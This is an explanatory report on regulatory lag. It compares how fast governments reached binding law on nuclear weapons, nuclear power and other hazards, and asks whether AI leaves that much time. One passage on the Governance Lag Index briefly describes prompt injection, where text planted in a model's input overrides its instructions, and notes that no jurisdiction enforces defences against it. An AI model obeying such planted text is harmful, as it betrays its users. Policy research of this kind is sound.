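# How long governments take to turn a recognised danger into binding law or treaty, and whether AI leaves that much time

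## How the delay is measured

Governments seldom make law about a new hazard as soon as someone describes it. Scientists publish a warning, officials take it up or ignore it, a legislature or diplomatic conference agrees on a text, and the text later becomes binding. Writers on technology policy call the whole interval regulatory lag or governance lag. It has lasted from a few weeks to several decades, depending on the hazard.

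The delay matters more now because some researchers expect AI systems that could do catastrophic harm, though they disagree about when. A forecast of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability is called an AI timeline. If the timeline is shorter than the delay, the law will come into force after the systems have reached that level. Researchers can estimate the delay from nuclear weapons, nuclear power, biological weapons, the ozone layer and a few other past cases. But the estimate depends heavily on which events mark the start and end of the delay, so anyone comparing cases has to settle that first.

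### The points on the clock

| Point | What happens | What evidence dates it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning date | Someone first sets out the hazard credibly in public | Publication of a scientific paper or expert report |
| Salience | The hazard stands high on the agenda of people who can make law | Official statements, hearings, proposals |
| Start of talks | Governments begin formal negotiations | The first session, or the first draft on the table |
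| Signature or enactment | States open a treaty for signing, or a legislature passes a statute | The date on the treaty or in the statute book |
| Entry into force | The law or treaty becomes binding on those it covers | The text itself, or a notice from the treaty's depositary (the body that keeps the original and collects ratifications) |
| Operative date | The first substantive duty applies, or someone can enforce it | The clauses on application, or the regulations that follow |

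Negotiating time runs from the start of formal talks to signature. Total delay runs from salience to entry into force, unless other end points are named. Total delay excludes the years between the warning and salience, which can be the longest stretch, because failing to notice a paper is a different failing from being slow to legislate. People exposed to the hazard wait through both periods. The inattention often ends with a triggering event, a sudden and visible harm or discovery that pushes the hazard to the top of the political agenda.

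The delay ends only with a binding measure, which means a statute, a regulation, a treaty or a UN Security Council decision that creates a legal duty. Pledges, guidelines and declarations may change behaviour, sometimes quickly, but they do not count because abandoning them breaks no law.

The measured delay depends heavily on the starting date, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows. States without nuclear weapons promise under the treaty not to acquire them. States began signing it on 1 July 1968, 22 years after Baruch put an American proposal for international control of atomic energy to a UN commission on 14 June 1946 (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). But the delay is less than three years if measured from 17 August 1965, when the United States put its first draft of a non-proliferation treaty before a disarmament conference in Geneva (NATO 2000, a collection of documents on the treaty).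 It is about ten months if measured from 24 August 1967, when Johnson announced a joint American and Soviet draft (Johnson 1967, *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*).

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how long the world went without a general agreement on the spread of nuclear weapons, the second is how long it took to negotiate a particular text, and the third is how long other governments took to accept what the two superpowers had already agreed. The 1965 date is the best starting point for measuring negotiating time, because the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968) traces the text to an American draft of August 1965 and a Soviet draft of the following month. Depending on the figure chosen, the same treaty can be used to argue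 that treaties are hopelessly slow (22 years) or the opposite (ten months). Anyone applying one of these figures to AI therefore has to specify what stage AI diplomacy has reached.

### Why a signed treaty does not yet bind

After signing a treaty, a state usually still has to ratify it to be bound by it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines ratification as the international act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. Signature normally fixes the text as authentic. The United Nations handbook on the closing provisions of treaties calls this "simple signature" and treats it as a statement that the state intends to give its consent later.

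In the meantime, a signature obliges the state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, from the UN's nuclear agency, describes this as an obligation of good faith. A state that has signed a treaty limiting some activity has not yet promised to keep within the limits.

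The gap between signing and ratifying a treaty gives a government time to seek approval at home, often from its legislature, and to pass any domestic law it needs in order to comply. States can skip ratification if they agree that signature alone will bind them. According to the United Nations, this is most common in treaties between two states and rare in modern treaties among many states. An agreement between two governments could therefore, in principle, become binding on the day they sign it.

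A treaty among many states also needs more than one ratification to enter into force. If a treaty specifies no number, by default every negotiating state must consent. No treaty deposited with the UN Secretary-General has used that rule, because universal consent is so hard to get. Drafters set a threshold instead. A 1956 convention on slavery needed two states, the 2003 convention on tobacco control needed forty, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The treaty normally enters into force between thirty days and twelve months after the last required ratification, which gives governments time to finish their domestic legislation.

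Some treaties also specify *which* states must ratify:

- The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.
- The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required at least eleven ratifications, from parties that accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986.
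- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires all 44 of the states listed in an annex, which gives each of them a veto. Thirty years on, it is still not in force.

The handbook says that conditions of this kind normally delay entry into force. Drafters accept the delay because a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, and may accomplish little if it enters into force without the most important ones. A low threshold brings a treaty into force early, which makes the total delay look short even if those states do not join for years.

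The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties opened for signature on 23 May 1969 and entered into force on 27 January 1980, more than ten years later. But under the Convention, negotiating states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications.

Domestic law has a gap of its own, between a statute and the regulations under it. A legislature passes the statute. A ministry or agency then writes regulations, using powers the statute gives it, and until those exist a duty may have very little content. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, a working paper on AI regulation, cites the American response to the financial crisis. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and Congress enacted the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months later, in July 2010. Wedd dates the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading on their own account,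 to July 2015. That is 82 months after the collapse, nearly four times as long, for what most people would regard as a single reform. (The European Union muddies the vocabulary here. An EU "regulation" such as the AI Act is a legislative act that applies directly in the member states, so for these purposes it counts as a statute.)

A regulator that already has the powers it needs can act without new legislation, which would take much longer. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes on 6 May 2010. By 10 June, five weeks later, the Securities and Exchange Commission had new rules for halting trading in individual shares.

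### Why salience is hard to date

Salience is harder to date than a warning. A warning usually appears in a dated document, although people can disagree about whether an earlier, more obscure paper deserves the credit. Salience is the degree of concern among officials, which can rise, fade and rise again, or reach one government years before another. One committee can hold a hearing that the rest of the legislature ignores. Speeches are unreliable evidence of concern because ministers may worry in private for months before making one, and they also make speeches about things they do not intend to act on.

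Hindsight makes salience harder to date. Someone who knows when a law passed will be tempted to date salience to the last dramatic event before it, because that event seems to have prompted the law. This leaves out earlier bursts of concern that produced no law, so the delay looks shorter than it was. The best available protection is to date salience from a recorded act, such as a hearing, a formal proposal or a statement by a head of government, and to name the act so that readers can pick a different one.

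In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (2023), the researcher Oliver Guest tries to define a similar threshold more sharply for AI. A risk awareness moment is a point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high among the relevant audiences that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Extreme risks are those at least as large as a global catastrophe, whether from accident, misuse or the way AI changes relations between competing actors. Extreme measures could include national regulation, unilateral action by security agencies, and agreements between countries or between AI companies. Guest mainly has in mind measures that would look very burdensome beforehand, with costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

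The definition deliberately allows for any cause of concern, such as a serious AI failure or a persuasive book. It also allows for opinion to shift suddenly or gradually, which is an advantage over the more familiar idea of a "warning shot", a harmful event that alerts people to something worse. And it makes explicit who must be concerned. An agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be convinced, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public too. So a country can have several risk awareness moments years apart, or none. Guest's example of a case with none is AI progress so fast that the public has no time to change its mind.

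Governments that recognise the danger may still not act. The measures may be too difficult to put in place quickly. Decision-makers who come to see how powerful AI could be may conclude that the benefits justify the danger. Governments may also all want an agreement but fail to reach one because each fears that the others will cheat.

Guest's threshold is more demanding than salience. A hazard can dominate hearings and summits while every costly measure remains politically impossible, in which case a delay measured from salience has begun but one measured from Guest's moment has not. However, no one can directly observe when such measures become possible. A government that reaches that moment and does nothing may leave the same record as one that never reached it. Guest calls the piece a quickly written blog post and warns that he has not checked its historical examples. He still uses the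 moment as the starting point for his forecast of about four years to a signed agreement between the United States and China, so the choice of starting point also affects when that agreement would be expected.

### Earlier attempts to compile the delays

Very few people have tried to collect these delays across technologies. One early attempt is a set of informal notes from June 2013, later posted to an online forum. According to the notes, almost all the research on regulatory lag concerned heavily regulated industries such as insurance, and hardly anyone had recorded how long a new technology goes without rules. The notes distinguish regulatory *delay*, in which a technology is ready but not yet permitted, from regulatory *lag*, in which the technology is already in use and the rules come later.

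The delay varies from case to case. Telephone hackers were selling devices for making free calls by 1971, and the United States passed its main computer-crime statutes in the mid-1980s. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became feasible in 1998 and still had no American statute of its own when the notes were written. For self-driving cars the gap was six years, from the first successful desert race in 2005 to a Nevada statute in 2011. But that statute permitted the cars more than it controlled them, since it mostly authorised testing and did not address the difficult questions of liability.

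The best-known figure, 17 to 23 years for aviation, comes from a reader's comment beneath the notes. It runs from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to British regulation in 1920, Soviet regulation in 1921 and the American Air Commerce Act of 1926. In 1903 there were no passengers to protect and hardly any aircraft. Counting instead from the exhibition flights of 1910 to 1916, which had frequent accidents, shortens the American figure by at least seven years. Commenters also disagreed about where to start counting for drones. One suggested the consumer models then coming onto the market, while another preferred the first major military use, or the year a civilian could first afford a drone capable of carrying a small bomb.

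The author concluded from this that AI could advance from modest to overwhelming capability over half a decade or more without any meaningful political control. That may be right, but the notes are weak evidence for it. They cover a handful of mostly American cases, drawn largely from press reports, with no stated rule for choosing them. None of the hazards threatened a catastrophe on the scale that people fear from AI, so legislators had less reason to hurry.

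Wedd is more systematic, at least in design. His Governance Lag Index uses four timestamps: the first empirical documentation of a failure (T_doc), the first non-binding framework that addresses it (T_framework), the enactment of legislation (T_enact), and the point at which a regulator can actually enforce it (T_enforce). The index adds up the three gaps:

GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

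The total delay is the time from documentation to enforcement, T_enforce − T_doc, because the two middle dates cancel when the gaps are added. The separate gaps could still show whether action on a hazard stalled before or after legislation.

Wedd applies the index to four historical cases and to AI, but does not apply its formula consistently to the historical cases. He reports a lag of about 4.5 months for aviation, from the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 to the worldwide grounding of the model in March 2019, and about four months for nuclear power, from the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 to a reactor shutdown that July. Both figures start at the accident, but the table lists the official inquiry of October 1979 as the documentation of the nuclear failure. With that date, the formula gives a lag of minus three months. In both cases, regulators also used powers they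 already had. The other two lags, about 7 years for the painkiller Vioxx and 82 months for finance, are measured to new legislation.

The AI row covers one flaw, prompt injection, in which text planted in a model's input overrides its instructions. Researchers documented it in September 2022, and as of March 2026 Wedd found no jurisdiction that had enacted and enforced a requirement to guard against it before deployment. The delay was therefore more than 40 months and still growing. That is longer than the aviation and nuclear delays but about half as long as the drug and finance delays, although Wedd writes that it "significantly exceeds" the historical precedents.

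Wedd cautions that companies often find a flaw in their own systems months before anyone publishes it. Any lag counted from public documentation is therefore shorter than the real one. He also says the index needs further work and validation. It covers four past cases, two of them measured differently from the other two, which is not yet enough to establish a normal delay.

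## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 22-year figure for the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts from Baruch's speech in June 1946, but by then people had already been arguing for two years about how to control atomic weapons. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, about a year before the first bomb test. He urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the project and to open negotiations on controlling it. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr predicted an arms race that only international control could prevent. He asked for a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to bombs that already existed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the years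 1944 to 1951, write that Bohr left the meeting believing he had made an impression on Roosevelt. Roosevelt's main impression, however, was that Bohr might be a security risk.

Bohr's warning was secret, so this report does not use it as the warning date. The public learned of the hazard on 6 August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. The warning, the triggering event and public attention therefore came at almost the same time, and governments lost no time through inattention.

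Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime scientific research, and his colleague James Conant advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years. In November 1945 Bush drew up the first plan with stages. Countries would share basic science, then admit UN inspectors while they gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes had taken a harder line, but he adopted a version of Bush's plan once he saw that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviet Union.

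Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy in Moscow in December 1945. The General Assembly created it in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *History of the nuclear non-proliferation regime*, all 51 member states voted in favour and asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments.

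### An international owner for the dangerous work

The United States still needed a detailed proposal. On 7 January 1946, Byrnes had set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which handed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the best-known member. The consultants delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) on 16 March. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

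The consultants started from the view that inspection alone would fail. If states may mine uranium for peaceful use, an inspector at a mine has to work out what the owner intends to do with the ore. But if only an international agency may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation whatever its owner intends because, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

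An Atomic Development Authority would therefore own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines and refineries. It would also own the plants that make bomb material, including the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. States and companies could still build research reactors, produce isotopes for medicine and industry, and eventually run power stations, but they would need a licence from the Authority, which would lease them the fuel. The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, so it would be the first to know if an activity on the safe list turned out to be dangerous.

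The consultants wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and facilities of their own. They did not claim that the plan would stop a determined government from doing this, so the security it offered was mostly protection against surprise.

The fuel was to be "denatured", meaning treated so that nobody could make a bomb with it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that experts of the time wrongly believed this was possible. The boundary between what states could do under licence and what they had to leave to the Authority would therefore have needed redrawing.

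The consultants expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years whatever happened, and they accepted that international control would end it sooner. But they also left governments to negotiate the hardest political question, which was the order in which the United States would give up its secrets, plants and bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said this order "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls", though not for whether the controls would work. In the meantime the United States would keep its bombs, and it would still be ahead if the scheme collapsed halfway.

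### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report and made several changes. He returned mining and refining to private industry, under inspection or licence. He wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States disclosed anything comparable. He also insisted that violators be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto the punishment.

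The veto clause got most of the attention. Time's 1946 report *Faces to the Sun* describes warm applause for the speech and much private grumbling among delegates that the clause was "unrealistic".

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order. States would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Two UN committees would then organise the exchange of scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would remain.

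| | Acheson-Lilienthal report (March 1946) | Baruch Plan (14 June 1946) | Gromyko Plan (19 June 1946) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns or leases them and runs them | Private industry runs them under inspection or licence | No international ownership |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns them | The Authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
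| American bombs | The United States gives them up late in a negotiated sequence | The same, with a survey of Soviet resources first | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Other states get early warning and respond | Swift punishment, with no veto | National courts punish offenders, and the veto applies |

Neither side could accept the other's first step. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States went on making bombs, and Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm before it knew whether anyone was cheating.

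Cables from Stalin's files show some movement in the Soviet position, so *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, slightly overstates the deadlock when it says that neither side budged in six months. The historian David Holloway describes the cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that the delegation seemed to oppose verification of any kind. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. But these bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Holloway does not think the offer means that either man considered an agreement possible or even desirable.

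At the end of December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but Holloway places it in the Commission, whose twelve members match the count.) Abstaining was enough to block the plan, because it went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly later approved the majority's recommendations, but its approval created no legal duty. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission's *International control of atomic energy and the prohibition of atomic weapons* (1949) presents those recommendations as the necessary basis for effective control.

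### Whether agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing one or two of its causes would not have changed the result. Any scheme needed stages, and each ordering of the stages favoured one side. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet plants to attack and Soviet society to foreigners, which Stalin would not allow. The two governments were also falling out over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran.

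Expecting to stay ahead for years gave American officials another reason not to compromise. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought that the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use what it had. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

The argument that a chance was missed rests mainly on Baruch's terms, and his contemporaries made it well. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the other states could respond however they chose, including by war, and a UN veto would not stop them. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, made the same argument in public. He also objected to the early survey because the Soviet Union had only two cards, he wrote, its uranium and the secrecy around its research, and Baruch was asking to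 see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

These are good criticisms of Baruch, but they do not show that a better negotiator would have succeeded. The Acheson-Lilienthal report also let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process, and the first detailed Soviet attack on Baruch's plan, published in *Pravda*, concentrated on that point. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko had helped to defeat the plan and so had some reason to remember it as doomed, but the date of the crash programme is evidence independent of his memory.

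The argument is weaker for the earlier period. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union in 1944, before Hiroshima had given Stalin such an urgent reason to build a bomb, but nobody tried it. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe list this among their "distant counterfactuals", but the death of a man in his sixties is not a remote possibility. They also warn that the episode is a single case, that one large shock could have changed its outcome, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American. Those warnings are hard to reconcile with "overdetermined" unless the word applies only from about the middle of 1946, a period for which the evidence supports it.

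If so, the years after 1946 are weak evidence of how fast diplomats can work. Governments had a detailed plan ten months after Hiroshima. They got no further because the United States preferred keeping the bomb, and the Soviet Union preferred getting it, to any bargain on offer.

### What happened during the delay

Negotiations did not slow either country's programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Carl Robichaud, a longtime funder of nuclear security work, notes in Asterisk that an American intelligence report earlier that year put the most likely date at mid-1953 and the earliest possible at 1950. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years was much closer.

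The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, far more powerful than an atomic bomb, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964.

Stockpiles grew even faster than the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe give fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. In 1946 Baruch offered, under conditions, to give up a handful of weapons that one country owned. Reviving his plan in 1959 would have meant dealing with thousands of warheads held by armed forces that had built their strategies around them.

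The delay also made violent alternatives respectable. While only the United States had nuclear weapons, several generals and well-known commentators argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, or for threatening to. Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, called for threats. But the public was tired of war, and officials were too confident of their lead to feel much urgency.

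Governments did create one lasting institution, the IAEA. Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it came into existence on 29 July 1957, three years and seven months later. It was much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946, since it owned no mines and states chose what to place under its inspection. Meanwhile, the United States was sharing civilian nuclear technology under the slogan "Atoms for Peace", which Robichaud argues helped more countries become able to build a bomb.

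### A smaller aim: the Irish resolutions

The second attempt began with Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry. Its minister for external affairs, Frank Aiken, thought disarmament was stuck and that the UN should at least stop more countries from getting the bomb. Mervyn O'Driscoll, a historian at University College Cork, uses Irish archives to trace Aiken's campaign in *The Aiken Factor*, published by the Wilson Center.

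Aiken set out the idea in a speech in September 1958 and submitted a draft on 17 October. It proposed that, during a pause in testing, states with nuclear weapons would not supply them to others and states without them would not try to make them. He met so much opposition that he withdrew the draft and asked for a vote on one paragraph, which merely acknowledged that more nuclear states would be bad for peace. The paragraph passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 countries abstained. The Soviet bloc voted for it, while countries aligned with the West abstained.

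NATO was the obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, European allies doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, and Washington wanted to reassure them by giving them some part in handling nuclear weapons. One result was the proposed Multilateral Force, which Burns (1969), in *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, describes as a fleet of twenty or more surface ships carrying Polaris missiles, with crews from several NATO countries and a veto for the American president over any launch. A promise not to spread nuclear weapons might have ruled out such a force.

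Aiken raised the issue again every year, and the General Assembly passed an Irish resolution in 1959 and a stronger one in 1960. Then Kennedy replaced Eisenhower, and the United States became willing to override its allies' doubts. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved Resolution 1665, which called for an agreement under which nuclear states would keep control of their weapons and not share information about making them, while other states would neither make nor receive them. O'Driscoll attributes the unanimity partly to the Irish, who had worded the text to avoid the question of sharing weapons within an alliance. That question was the main dispute, and it was left for the treaty negotiations.

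In January 1961 Seán MacEntee, Ireland's deputy prime minister, objected that Aiken's proposed rule would let some countries keep the bomb but not others, and asked how anyone would enforce it. Governments repeated both objections for the rest of the decade.

### The test ban and the drafts

The first binding limit on nuclear weapons covered testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. Only those three had to ratify it for it to enter into force, which it did about two months later, on 10 October. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground tests because the three governments, which had been discussing a complete ban since October 1958, could not agree on inspections to check for them.

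American officials had come to see a complete test ban as a way to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The partial ban did little to slow that spread. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb fourteen months after the signing. Kennedy had warned in March 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers.

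Most of the following dates in the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty come from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

- **August and September 1965:** The United States and then the Soviet Union put drafts before the disarmament committee in Geneva.
- **November 1965:** The General Assembly laid down five principles for a treaty. One was that it should leave no loopholes, and another that nuclear and non-nuclear states should carry balanced obligations.
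- **24 August 1967:** The two superpowers submitted identical drafts. These had no agreed text on inspection and no separate article on disarmament.
- **January to May 1968:** They revised the text under pressure from West Germany and from countries outside the two blocs, adding both.
- **12 June 1968:** The General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.
- **1 July 1968:** The treaty opened for signature.
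- **5 March 1970:** The treaty entered into force with 46 parties. It had needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states.

The National Security Archive dates the start of real drafting to 1967, although there were drafts of the treaty in 1965. Inspection took the longest to negotiate. The western European countries in Euratom, their joint atomic agency, already inspected one another and saw no reason to let in the IAEA. The Soviet Union distrusted a system in which NATO members checked other NATO members. Early in 1967, American officials proposed fitting Euratom's inspections into the IAEA's, and everyone accepted a compromise about a year later.

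### Why the superpowers agreed this time

By then, both governments feared the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries more than they feared an agreement with each other. The Soviet Union was determined above all that West Germany should not get them. Kennedy and the British shared some of that worry, and were also worried about Israel, India and China. China's nuclear test in October 1964 made it easy to imagine India and Japan building their own weapons next.

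The Multilateral Force was still an obstacle to a treaty. Washington had designed it to give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions without a bomb of its own, but Moscow saw it as giving West Germany a share of control over nuclear weapons, and most European governments disliked it too. The plan was already fading by August 1965, when the first American draft treaty appeared. Officials at the Pentagon and elsewhere increasingly preferred to give the Germans a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy without owning any ships or missiles.

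West Germany still had to accept the result. Its diplomats asked American officials whether the treaty would leave in place the existing NATO arrangements that would give German forces access to American warheads in a war. The head of the American disarmament agency answered that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. He preferred not to press the point with the Soviets.

The two governments also had to give up little under the treaty of 1968. The plans of 1946 had required the United States to surrender its bombs and the Soviet Union to open its territory. Under the treaty, both kept their arsenals and the inspectors went to other countries, so the conflict between monitoring and military secrecy that had wrecked the earlier talks barely arose between them. O'Driscoll credits Aiken with recognising in 1958 that the nuclear powers were strong enough to build a global agreement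 and would both gain from one.

Other governments saw that the treaty demanded sacrifices from countries without nuclear weapons. Italian officials complained about "second-class status". Indira Gandhi's India, which lay between China and Pakistan, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and Pakistan would not sign unless India did. Brazil called the treaty an affront to its sovereignty, and Argentina and Chile stayed out while Brazil did. Australia's prime minister did not want to renounce the bomb for 25 years without knowing what would happen in the region.

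### Counting the delay

| Starting point | To signature | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 22.9 years | 24.6 years |
| Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | 22.0 years | 23.7 years |
| First Irish draft, 17 October 1958 | 9.7 years | 11.4 years |
| First American draft, 17 August 1965 | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |

The periods in the first two rows are long partly because no government was formally proposing a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half of that time. They also mix two hazards, since Baruch wanted to address the existence of national nuclear arsenals, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses the number of countries that have them.

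For the spread of nuclear weapons, the Irish draft is the better starting point, because it contains recognisably the same bargain that states signed ten years later. Counting from that draft gives a total delay of 11.4 years. Even this may overstate how long the governments that mattered had been paying attention, given the 44 abstentions in 1958. Counting from the unanimous resolution of December 1961 gives a little over eight years. Nearly four of those years passed before the first American draft, mostly while the US government decided what to do about the Multilateral Force.

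The 2.9 years from the first American draft to signature are short because so much had happened before them. Ratification then added 20 months.

France and China, both nuclear powers by 1964, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it entered into force and 46 years after Baruch's speech.

### Limits on spread, and no international control

Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept IAEA inspection. The five that had already tested nuclear weapons promise not to help anyone else get them. All parties may develop nuclear power. Article VI commits the nuclear states to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but sets no deadline. The journalist Fred Kaplan thought Article VI was so loose that it was amazing anyone had taken it seriously.

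The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have taken uranium mines and enrichment plants, which concentrate the part of uranium that bombs need, out of national control, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries keep them. Before any country had signed the treaty, a State Department analyst saw that a member could legally get most of the way to a bomb, a stage American officials called "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw and finish the bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to develop nuclear weapons.

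The treaty was weak at first, and Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence. India's nuclear test in 1974 pushed governments to tighten it. They agreed on a list of equipment that exporters could sell only under IAEA safeguards, and the main suppliers formed a group to coordinate their sales. In 1991 it emerged that inspectors had missed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme. The IAEA responded with stricter inspection rules in 1997, but these apply only to states that accept them.

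Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. How much of that is due to the treaty is uncertain. The Norwegian analysts Maerli and Lodgaard believe the number would be much higher without it. The political scientist Etel Solingen credits it with some successes but thinks domestic politics, especially leaders' concern with staying in office, may have mattered more. American guarantees to allies and Soviet control over eastern Europe also helped limit the number, and the effects of all these factors are hard to separate.

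The treaty did not restrain the superpowers' stockpiles. According to Robichaud, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

So the delay has not ended for the hazard that Bohr and Baruch described. In July 2017, states voted 122 to 1 to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. It entered into force in January 2021, but it binds only the countries that join, and none of the nine with nuclear weapons has joined.

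## Nuclear power: licensing before and after accidents

States signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty 23 years after the first bombs, but the United States had laws governing civilian nuclear power before it had a full-scale nuclear power station. Congress put atomic energy under a government monopoly in 1946, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to build reactors under licence. The first full-scale American station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957.

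### From monopoly to licences

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after Hiroshima and seven weeks after the Baruch Plan. The Act created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission and gave the government what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls a virtual monopoly of the technology. Private companies could not use it commercially.

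A year is very fast, but Congress was mainly worried about keeping weapons secrets from the Soviet Union. The Act mentioned peaceful uses only in passing. Its ban on private reactors protected the public from badly run ones, but this was a side effect.

Eight years later the same rivalry led Congress to loosen government control of nuclear technology. Britain and the Soviet Union were both working on nuclear electricity, and one commissioner warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that could draw countries in need of energy towards Moscow. Utilities complained at hearings that year that secrecy kept them from the data they needed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August, ended the monopoly on technical information and let companies own reactors under licence. It also required the Commission to write rules protecting the public from radiation.

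No reactor accident had prompted this, and the few opinion polls on nuclear power showed that people liked the idea. But the people in charge knew about the hazard. A General Electric manager told Congress in 1954 that accidents were possible however careful the industry was.

### Two steps and an outside committee

The Commission published its main reactor rules in January 1956, about 17 months after the Act. Its staff had to write them without knowing how radiation would change the materials inside a reactor, or how long steel would last under stress there. Companies were also proposing several quite different designs. Universal standards were out of the question, so the Commission judged each application separately, in two steps:

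1. The company described the site, the design, the safety features and how it would run the plant. The Commission's staff reviewed this, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The commissioners then decided whether to grant a construction permit.
2. After building the plant, the company supplied the final safety data. The commissioners decided whether to grant an operating licence, without which it could not load fuel.

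A company could get a provisional permit before it had all its technical data. The Commission only needed enough information for "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of that *general type* could run at that site without undue risk. Before the reactor could operate, the Commission had to make a finding about the *final design*.

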